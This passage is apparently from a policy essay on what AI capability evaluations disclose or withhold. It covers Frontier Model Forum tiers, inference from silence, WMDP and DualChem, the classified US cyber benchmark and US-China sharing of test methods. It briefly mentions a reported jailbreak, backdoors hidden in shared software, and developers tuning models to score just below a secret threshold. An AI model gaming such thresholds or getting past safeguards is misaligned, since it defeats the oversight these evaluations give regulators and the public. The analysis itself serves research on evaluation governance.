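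| 3 | Private | Training data, private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

Trusted networks include government agencies, other AI developers and trusted researchers. Tier 3 information goes only to those who need it to make decisions about the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency.

A public report would name the scientific field, perhaps as narrowly as virology, and describe the kind of test. It would include a sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, blacked out, but not a fully specified threat model. In the parking example, the public might learn that the evaluator feared residents would forge permits at home, while trusted partners would also learn each step of the forgery. For threats that could cause very great harm, the Forum would withhold most of the threat model from trusted partners too.

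According to the Forum, outsiders who can see how a test works can repeat it, improve on it and trust its results, but a report may also create an attention hazard by alerting people to ways of misusing AI. The Forum therefore advises evaluators to share something more widely only when they are highly confident that it is safe. For example, many of the experts wanted elicitation methods in the public tier, but there was no consensus, so the methods went into Tier 2.

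The last column of the table lists the items that the Forum marked with an asterisk because evaluators may need to move them to another tier after seeing the results. For example, a report should normally name the models it covers, unless the results show that one of them has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. An evaluator may also share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. The Forum's footnotes allow similar flexibility for two items without an asterisk. Depending on the results, evaluators may keep the exact sub-field private or describe the participants only in general terms.

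Readers can use these exceptions to infer what a report withholds. Suppose a report names nine of its ten models and calls the other Model J. The only reason the Forum gives for hiding a model's name is a worrying result, so a reader who knows that the evaluator follows the Forum's rules will suspect that Model J did alarmingly well. The reader may also guess that Model J is unreleased, since the Forum recommends naming models that are already public, although another passage in its brief doesn't make that exception. Removing all ten names would protect Model J better but make the report much less useful.

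### Reading silence

Readers can draw the same inference when a developer publishes no details at all. Suppose 100 developers each test a model on the same dangerous laboratory task, and 20 of the models succeed. If 90% of developers withhold details of the test after a success but only 10% do so after a failure, 18 developers will be silent about a success and 8 about a failure. A reader who knows these rates can infer a 69% chance (18 in 26) that a silent developer's model succeeded.

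The table compares this with two other patterns of behaviour.

| Withhold after a success | Withhold after a failure | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent developer's model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |

Developers hide successes equally often in the first two rows. The reader learns much less from silence in the second because the 18 silent developers whose models succeeded are mixed with 48 whose models failed. The calculation depends on how often developers are silent, not on their motives, so a developer that withholds details to protect the public reveals as much as one protecting its reputation.

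Economists have studied a stronger version of this inference. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, buyers may be right to assume the worst about any seller who says nothing. Suppose every AI developer has a verified risk grade from 1 (safest) to 5 and wants to look safe. Developers with a 1 publish their grade. Readers then know that a silent developer has at least a 2, so developers with a 2 also publish, to avoid being taken for a 3 or worse. The same reasoning applies to developers with a 3, and then to those with a 4. Only developers with a 5 gain nothing by publishing, so readers can infer that any developer who stays silent has a 5.

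This result depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet. Readers must know that a silent developer has a result. Suppose that only half of the 100 developers ran the laboratory test, that readers can't tell which half, and that those with results behave as in the first row of the table. Ten developers have then seen a success. Nine of them are silent, along with four that saw a failure and the 50 that ran no test. The chance that a silent developer has seen a success is therefore 9 in 63, or 14%, compared with 10% for developers in general.

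Developers must also be able to publish results without using weeks of staff time or exposing trade secrets. Otherwise, those with middling grades may not publish, and readers can't distinguish them from those with the worst grades. Readers must be able to check the claims, too. If a developer could falsely report that its model had failed, a published failure would be less reassuring and silence would look less suspicious.

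Readers also need to know what impression the developer wants to make. A developer may want regulators to think its model is harmless and investors to think it is very good at biology. A high score would impress investors but worry regulators, so the developer's silence about a score is harder to interpret.

Finally, readers have to notice that results are missing and draw the right conclusion. In the diagram experiment that Heuer described, even experts mostly overlooked the missing branches. To argue for better reporting of AI tests, McCaslin and colleagues use the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Many patients were at risk during that time. If doctors and regulators had treated the missing data as bad news from the start, Merck would have gained little by hiding it.

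SecureBio, which wrote the virology test that has been hardest for models to saturate, is an example of how these conditions work in practice. Its policy is to publish its own report alongside the developer's when it considers public disclosure appropriate. A missing report would be only weak evidence of a high score that was too sensitive to publish, because a high score clearly doesn't keep SecureBio from publishing. It did publish scores on which GPT-5.5 beat almost all the human experts.

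The Forum's rules also leave readers less to infer than the first row of the table suggests. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum expects that evaluators may withhold most of the harmful details but still publish the overall level of risk. Readers would then learn of the danger directly, and the missing details would at most show which part of the test led to that finding. What readers can infer from missing results matters more when the evaluator also withholds the overall finding, which the Forum allows when the finding would confirm a specific new biological threat.

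### Openness about what models cannot do

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts want evaluators to be more open about every kind of information when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These experts reason that the details can do less harm because the evaluator has already checked that the capability is absent. Outsiders also need the details to check the claim, because a low score may only mean that the evaluator did a poor job of eliciting the capability. If evaluators followed this practice, silence would be a stronger sign that they had found a dangerous capability.

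Outside checks are needed, but the claim about harm is only partly right. A test's contents can be harmful even if a model fails it, because a detailed threat model could still guide a person, and next year's model may pass the same test.

Publishing more details when models fail would also expose the developers that stay silent. If developers published details after 99% of failures instead of 90%, and still withheld them after 90% of successes, there would be a 96% chance that a silent developer's model had succeeded. The results that most need expert criticism would also get the least, so few outsiders could point out the mistake if an evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was dangerous.

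A reporting standard from later in 2025 reduces this last problem. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for describing chemistry and biology benchmarks in model reports, the documents that developers publish about new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer can leave out a detail that is too sensitive to publish without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

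Such a statement lets someone outside the company check an alarming result. It reveals little if developers get one for every test, but if they ask for one only after a worrying result, having a statement suggests such a result as strongly as silence does.

The criterion on threat models requires a report to describe the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI capability that would help. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, who struggle with specialised laboratory techniques. This description is much less detailed than a full specification, so a developer could probably publish it and still follow the Forum's rules.

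A report that fully meets the standard also states which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether the evaluator chose them before running the test. In the sample text, a score below the novices' 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score calls for more testing. A threshold chosen in advance can't reflect the result of that test, although it may reflect results from earlier tests.

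The standard also calls for at least one example question and answer from each test. In the sample, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps. They leave in the approximate length of the missing text and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test, so readers can judge how demanding the task is. But redactions can also reveal what the evaluator considers dangerous. If a report named the pathogen in every example but one, that one would stand out. Hiding every pathogen's name, dangerous or not, would avoid this.

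A checklist makes omissions easier to notice. Reed (2025) and two co-authors used this checklist in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. For now, a missing item is weak evidence that a developer is keeping something secret, because developers write these reports in a hurry and have no agreed standard for what to include. If nearly all developers adopted the checklist, an omission would be stronger evidence, because fewer omissions would have innocent explanations.

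### Publishing threat models and results

Some security experts would publish far more. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that software makers should publish their documents recording what could go wrong with a product and how they have guarded against it. Customers could then see which attacks the designers had anticipated, and outsiders could point out any they had missed. Sharing the documents under a confidentiality agreement brings some of these benefits, but without the public discussion.

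Kohnfelder and Shostack's examples include Apple and Google's system for telling phone users when they had been near someone with Covid-19. Many critics objected to features they had only imagined, or feared that nobody had analysed the risks. A public document on risks and safeguards addressed both concerns. Kohnfelder and Shostack also expect readers to learn from gaps. If a threat model leaves out an obvious danger, the maker may have spent too little on security, or its concerns may differ from the customer's. In an AI test, the omission could also be due to secrecy.

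The argument applies only partly to biology. A software maker can usually publish a threat together with the defence against it. A detailed biological threat model may describe a weakness that nobody can fix quickly, and publishing it would then probably help attackers more than defenders. The argument therefore supports publishing the kind of summary STREAM calls for, but not the full specification the Forum reserves for trusted networks.

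AI safety researchers debated a broader case for openness in 2023, when evaluators were beginning to test whether language models could carry out long tasks on their own. Supporters of sharing tasks and results argued that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions against risks such as theft. They also expected governments to act mainly on evidence of what models can do. Developers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

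The main drawback these supporters weighed was that publication might speed up AI development by attracting investment or giving researchers ideas. An evaluator who tests for help with biological weapons also has to consider what a criminal could learn from the published material. That is a stronger reason to withhold the tasks than the scores, since no one can learn how to make a weapon from a score.

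One suggestion in that debate was to publish only the best score on each task across all models tested. Governments would learn that a dangerous capability existed, but a criminal would not learn which model to use. A rival state would still learn how well the best model did on each task, so this approach would not suit an evaluator who wants to keep that secret.

### What two proxy benchmarks held back

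Proxy tasks make some of these decisions easier because their contents are less dangerous. An early example is WMDP, the set of multiple-choice tests that includes WMDP-Bio. Its questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need, and its designers filtered out sensitive material before publishing the rest in 2024.

WMDP is now of limited use for comparing strong models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and between 65% and 77% on its 408 chemistry questions. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall instead of help that somebody could act on. That weakness is hard to separate from what makes a proxy safe, because questions further from real misuse are safer but also reveal less about danger when a model answers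 them correctly.

WMDP's designers removed material they considered hazardous, but readers can see only the questions that were published. A topic may be missing because the designers deleted questions about it or because they never wrote any. An expert who knew what a thorough test should cover could list the missing topics, but would have to guess why each was missing. Even a correct guess would probably reveal only the designers' opinion of the topic, not a finding about a model's capabilities, because they could judge a question dangerous without testing any model on it.

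DualChem, a newer chemistry test, has a different boundary. The AI company Scale released it on 28 October 2026 with a US government institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at NIST. Its 600 questions concern laboratory work that could serve either legitimate research or harm, such as synthesis and purification. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that more than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model's help and about 48% with it. Models often recognised that a question might have a harmful use but answered it anyway.

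Scale published these results, the number of questions and several of the areas they cover, but it kept the questions private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models learn widely distributed tests and then score higher than their real ability warrants, so a trustworthy test needs questions that no model has seen. This reason would apply even if all the questions were harmless. Because Scale withheld the whole set, its choice of what to publish doesn't show which questions it or the government considers most dangerous. WMDP's designers judged what was safe to release, so their choice does contain that information, even if readers can't easily extract it.

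DualChem's method is secret, but Scale announced the main findings, so readers did not need to infer them from the design.

Readers might still want to infer why the government wanted this test. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. That choice is weak evidence of any secret finding, because chemical weapons are a standard concern in AI safety policies and in the European Union's code of practice. The government's later choices could reveal more. Fenkell said Scale could easily build similar tests in any domain the government cared about, but would not give details of other work with CAISSI.

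## The classified US benchmark for AI cyber capabilities

The US government keeps its test of AI cyberattack skills secret, along with the pass mark and the results, whereas Scale kept DualChem's questions private but published the scores. Outsiders can only infer what the government has found from officials' public actions, such as delaying a model's release.

### What the order created

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

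The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

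The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that some models may escape review because their developers decline to take part or because the criteria are too narrow. An outsider therefore can't conclude that a model released without a review fell below the threshold.

Agencies may share these assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't specify how much detail an assessment contains. A developer could learn more than the public even from a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI, for example, could compare the answers for several of its models with those models' unpublished ExploitGym scores to estimate the level of ability the government considers too high.

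### The halt to public reports

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI is the NIST office that later worked with Scale on DualChem under a new name. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally.

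The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this, and its spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Two months later, Congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department, still asking for the specific justification for the pause.

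Because the pause covers every report, CAISI's silence about any one model reveals nothing about how that model did.

The start of the pause could still be a clue, because a frightening test result in early June might have prompted it. But a dispute over CAISI was already under way, and it could explain the pause without a secret finding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Officials were also arguing over whether the new order duplicated CAISI's work.

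The pause also stopped reports that had little to do with American models. In a letter, Senator Budd praised CAISI for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and acknowledged that adversaries could steal technology, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

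### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but refused to disclose it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) noted that the order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described the framework as unclassified. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

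Protect Democracy, a non-profit that brings lawsuits over government power, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. On 1 September, it sued four government bodies in a federal court in Washington over a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Two weeks later, the group had 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

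Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government replied with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

| Record | Number | Pages | Date in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
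| Draft executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| Messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

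The government withheld every page, but the index shows that officials were clearing partners for a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The following day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, and hours later Anthropic announced that the government would let a small group use Mythos 5 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The earliest message in the index therefore probably concerned one of these two models. Drawing that inference requires combining the dates in the index with the model names in the news story, which is the kind of combination that government lawyers warn judges about in mosaic cases.

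The last message suggests that at least one covered model was still in restricted release in mid-September. The number of messages is less useful, because one model could require many. Officials may also have added the word "covered" when they wrote the index in October, so the dates don't prove that the NSA had set its threshold by June.

The government's use of Exemption 1 for the framework is odd, because the press had described it as unclassified. The document may contain a classified passage, such as the threshold, or officials may have classified it after August. The government says it can't separate any part for release. A judge could check that by reading seven pages in private, but Perlin found that judges rarely reject such claims. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

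### What outsiders can still see

The order names the test's domain, but this reveals very little because cyberattack skills are such a common subject for AI tests. There was also a public reason for the timing, since Anthropic had warned earlier in 2026 that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws. Another reason to want a new test was that public cyber benchmarks were saturating.

The benchmark doesn't cover biology, even though the Journal reported that officials were worried about biological weapons. The NSA's expertise in computer networks and codes is a simpler explanation for the omission than the possibility that the government tested models for biological risks and found nothing.

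Delayed releases are more informative, because they concern particular models. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and released it more widely on 9 July. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

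Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the June directive to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. In that account, officials did not rely on any formal test or agreed threshold. If that account is right, the directive is evidence that the safeguards were weak, and an outsider would be wrong to use it to estimate the secret threshold.

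GPT-5.6 Sol is a better guide to the government's threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had not reached the "critical" cyber level in OpenAI's policy. If the government restricted the model because of its capabilities, its threshold was lower than OpenAI's. That would make sense, since officials who only want to examine a model before release can set a lower threshold than a company deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe. However, the agencies still had five weeks left to set the threshold, so officials may have restricted the model only out of caution.

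### Estimating a secret threshold

Outsiders could take this reasoning further if they knew which models the government had designated. Suppose four models have scores on a public cyber benchmark.

| Model | Public score | Designated as covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | No |
| B | 55 | No |
| C | 62 | Yes |
| D | 70 | Yes |

If the secret test ranks models in the same order as the public one, the threshold is equivalent to a public score above 55 and no higher than 62. To put it in symbols, let g(s) be the secret score of a model whose public score is s, and let T be the secret threshold. The government designates a model when g(s) ≥ T. As long as g rises with s:

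g(55) < T ≤ g(62)

The reader still doesn't know T, which could be 12 or 900 on the secret test's scale, and hasn't learned anything about the tasks. But the reader can predict that a new model with a public score of 75 will be covered and that one with a score of 50 will not. Each decision about a model in the gap narrows it. If the government designates a model that scores 58, the gap shrinks to between 55 and 58. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to between 58 and 62. Designating a model that scores 90 adds no information, because the reader already expected it.

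Two tests rarely rank models identically. Suppose that, after conversion to the public scale, secret scores differ from public ones by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. If the reader initially considered every threshold equally likely, the chance that the threshold lies between 55 and 62 is only about 52%. A range with a 90% chance of including it would run from about 50 to 66.

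A decision that doesn't match the public test's ranking can reveal more than one that does. If the government designated Model B but not the higher-ranked Model C, the reader would learn less about the threshold but would have reason to think that the secret test measures something the public one misses. If Model B was known for its mathematics, the reader might guess that the secret test includes code-breaking. An official who wanted to hide the test's content would have to worry most about these exceptions.

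In practice, the government doesn't publish designations, and some of its decisions may leave no visible trace. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. Relying on release delays could therefore mislead a reader. If the NSA had designated Model B and finished its review before the planned launch date, outsiders would have seen an ordinary launch, counted B as below the threshold, and placed the threshold too high.

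The government could also make its reviews less revealing by examining every model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to every model. If the NSA held every new model for the same 30 days, the wait would reveal nothing about any of them. Restrictions imposed afterward would still suggest that a model was dangerous, and developers of harmless models would lose a month for the sake of secrecy.

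### The encryption warning of December 2026

The government kept at least one important cyber finding secret for months. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private discussions had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, but it is unclear whether all the companies did. The executive order was public throughout, but nothing in it suggested a concern about encryption in particular.

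The secret began to come out on 2 December, when the NSA had to act on it and called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, which uses newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies.

A careful reader could have worked out roughly where the problem was. The NSA's advice to hurry towards post-quantum encryption made more sense if the new flaw was in the older methods that people were supposed to abandon. Readers might naturally have assumed that the agency was alarmed by Anthropic's announcement, two days earlier, that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, but it would hardly have told everybody to hurry towards methods it had just learned were weak.

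On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption in current use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies said the flaws were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier result and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not publish their methods.

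This inference was easier than one from a test design alone, because the NSA had already given readers much of the answer by mentioning the companies' disclosures. The case also shows a limit to hiding the design. The classified benchmark gave outsiders no tasks to study, but the NSA still had to tell organisations to replace their encryption. NIST had the same problem in 1994, when it could hide the flaw in its hash standard but had to publish the correction.

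### The case for secrecy and the objections

The administration has not published a detailed argument for hiding the framework. In a letter to Protect Democracy, it claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Forlini found it unclear whether security was the main reason.

There are good security reasons to hide the test's tasks. The NSA's best tasks may draw on software flaws or attack methods that rivals don't know, so publishing the tasks would reveal those as well as the test's findings. If the tasks or the threshold leaked to developers, one could train a model to score just below the threshold. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models, and calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

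That argument is harder to make for the whole framework. The order describes it as a set of procedures for confidentiality, access and the choice of partners, and most such rules would not help anyone attack a network or estimate a model's ability. The names of trusted partners are a harder case, because a foreign spy could use them to work out which companies to steal an unreleased model from. The government could withhold those names and any threshold in the document, and publish the rest.

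Protect Democracy's main worry is abuse. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. It points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. Deana El-Mallawany, its lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret criteria also lead to mistakes that more openness could prevent.

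In June, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw models it had already launched, while OpenAI was able to start with a limited release and expand it within two weeks. The difference in treatment may have been fair, since Anthropic's models were already public and somebody had reportedly found a way around their safeguards. But Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were concerned about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If the criteria were published, outsiders could at least check whether the government treated similar models alike.

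The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about error. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. A flawed test could let a dangerous model through or hold back a harmless one, and nobody outside the process would know.

The federation's remedy would keep the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Using cleared assessors answers the argument that any outside check would expose the tasks. But the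 centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Their checks would also do little to address Protect Democracy's complaint, because the public would still have to trust an assessment it couldn't read.

The framework's secrecy has also left other governments uncertain. In August, when Axios published *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the secrecy still left it unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

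## Proposals for rival states to share evaluation methods

In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three months earlier, the White House had left its allies unsure of their place in its testing framework.

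A rival government is the reader best equipped to infer a finding from a test's design. It employs professional analysts to draw such inferences, and it may have secret intelligence that supplies the missing information, as the foreign organisation in *Halkin* would have had. In talks, it can also ask why the other side designed a test in a particular way.

### The talks between the United States and China

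At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side is likely to search whatever the other shares for clues.

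By early September, the United States wanted to discuss cooperating with China to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Later that month, the two countries proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that mistrust remained an obstacle.

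After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". That could include testing methods, but it doesn't commit either side to sharing them.

Bessent's speech put testing methods on the agenda, at least for the American side. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described how the two leaders' positions differed. A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).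 In early December, it was still unclear whether the two sides had exchanged any testing methods.

"Best practices" could mean anything from general advice on when to test a model to the test tasks themselves. How much a rival could infer depends largely on which of these a state shares.

### What experts think rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint research could make AI models everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other important technology, such as the layout of a country's computer networks. It could also give the rival's staff a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

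They considered how serious these risks would be in four research areas: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, common protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, but didn't advise rivals to avoid the harder areas. These are expert judgements based on reasoning and historical examples, not measurements.

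Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Verification is also relatively safe because it checks an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, though an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see the locks and cameras. But an evaluation is meant to uncover facts that may be new even to the model's owner, so two governments can't fully agree beforehand on what it will reveal.

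Bucknall and colleagues' first specific worry about evaluations is elicitation. A government that shares its best elicitation methods may help its rival make the rival's own models more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

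A second worry is that a test gives a rival's developers a score to aim for. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also warns that developers could use a test of cyberattack skills to train those skills into a model. But anyone can already use public benchmarks such as ExploitGym this way. A government's test adds to the danger mainly if it measures something public tests miss, and such a test is also more likely to reflect a secret finding.

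The third worry is that sharing an evaluation could reveal sensitive knowledge about the domain it tests. To estimate how much damage an AI-led cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, for example, an evaluator may need to know where the grid is weak.

Even if a government removed the elicitation methods, the best tasks and every detail of its power grid from a test, a rival could still learn something from the test's subject and difficulty.

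RAND's commentary suggests that the United States might be safer avoiding technical cooperation altogether and instead discussing subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. It argues that even if China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same technical secrets anyway, a lead of just a few months could matter.

The commentary also draws on a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A test for dangerous capabilities is harder to share without revealing secrets, because its designers draw on what they know about their own models when deciding what to test and how difficult to make the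 test.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme for sharing between friendlier governments. It covers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies. Like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for companies, it sorts information by sensitivity.

Thurnherr puts evaluation standards, software for running tests, and definitions of an AI incident among the "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default. Detailed methods, including tasks and elicitation, fall into a "Gray Area", where the institutes should decide case by case. Results of pre-release tests are "High Trust" until the model is released, so the institutes should normally withhold them from the network but might share them with a particular ally. After the release, the results move into the "Gray Area". A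 rival should presumably get no more than the network does, so the scheme suggests an upper limit on what the United States could safely share with China.

Even evaluation standards, the safest category to share, can reveal secret findings. Thurnherr uses the term for answers to questions such as which models to test and how. The NSA's secret threshold for a covered frontier model is one such standard. If officials chose the threshold after seeing how models did on the classified benchmark, it contains information about those results. A standard is safe to share only if its writers would have written the same one without any secret findings.

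*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities drafted for an April 2025 conference and revised with its participants. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They contributed as individuals, so the document doesn't bind their governments. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

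The Singapore document describes some research on dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest". It gives the example of a country that discovers a new AI system could help criminals around the world, and warns others so that they can prepare. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. The country would then share its finding but may keep part of its method secret, which is the opposite of sharing a test and hiding the results.

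The three documents agree that general standards are safer to share than elicitation methods, but they aren't three independent sources. Thurnherr also co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' paper, and Siddiqui and several other co-authors contributed to the Singapore document.

### Leaving out sensitive domains

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid exposing sensitive knowledge by collaborating only on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased answers. This would protect the content of the most dangerous tests. Whether it would also protect findings depends on how each government decides what to leave out.

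Suppose a government decides, domain by domain, whether to share its tests. Its rival initially estimates a 20% chance that the government has a dangerous finding in any given domain. The table shows how that estimate changes under three illustrative policies.

| Policy | Chance of excluding a domain with a finding | Chance of excluding a domain without one | Rival's estimate if the domain is excluded | Rival's estimate if the domain is shared |
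|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude domains mainly because of findings | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Exclude sensitive domains, with a few exceptions | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Exclude the whole category in advance | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never shared |

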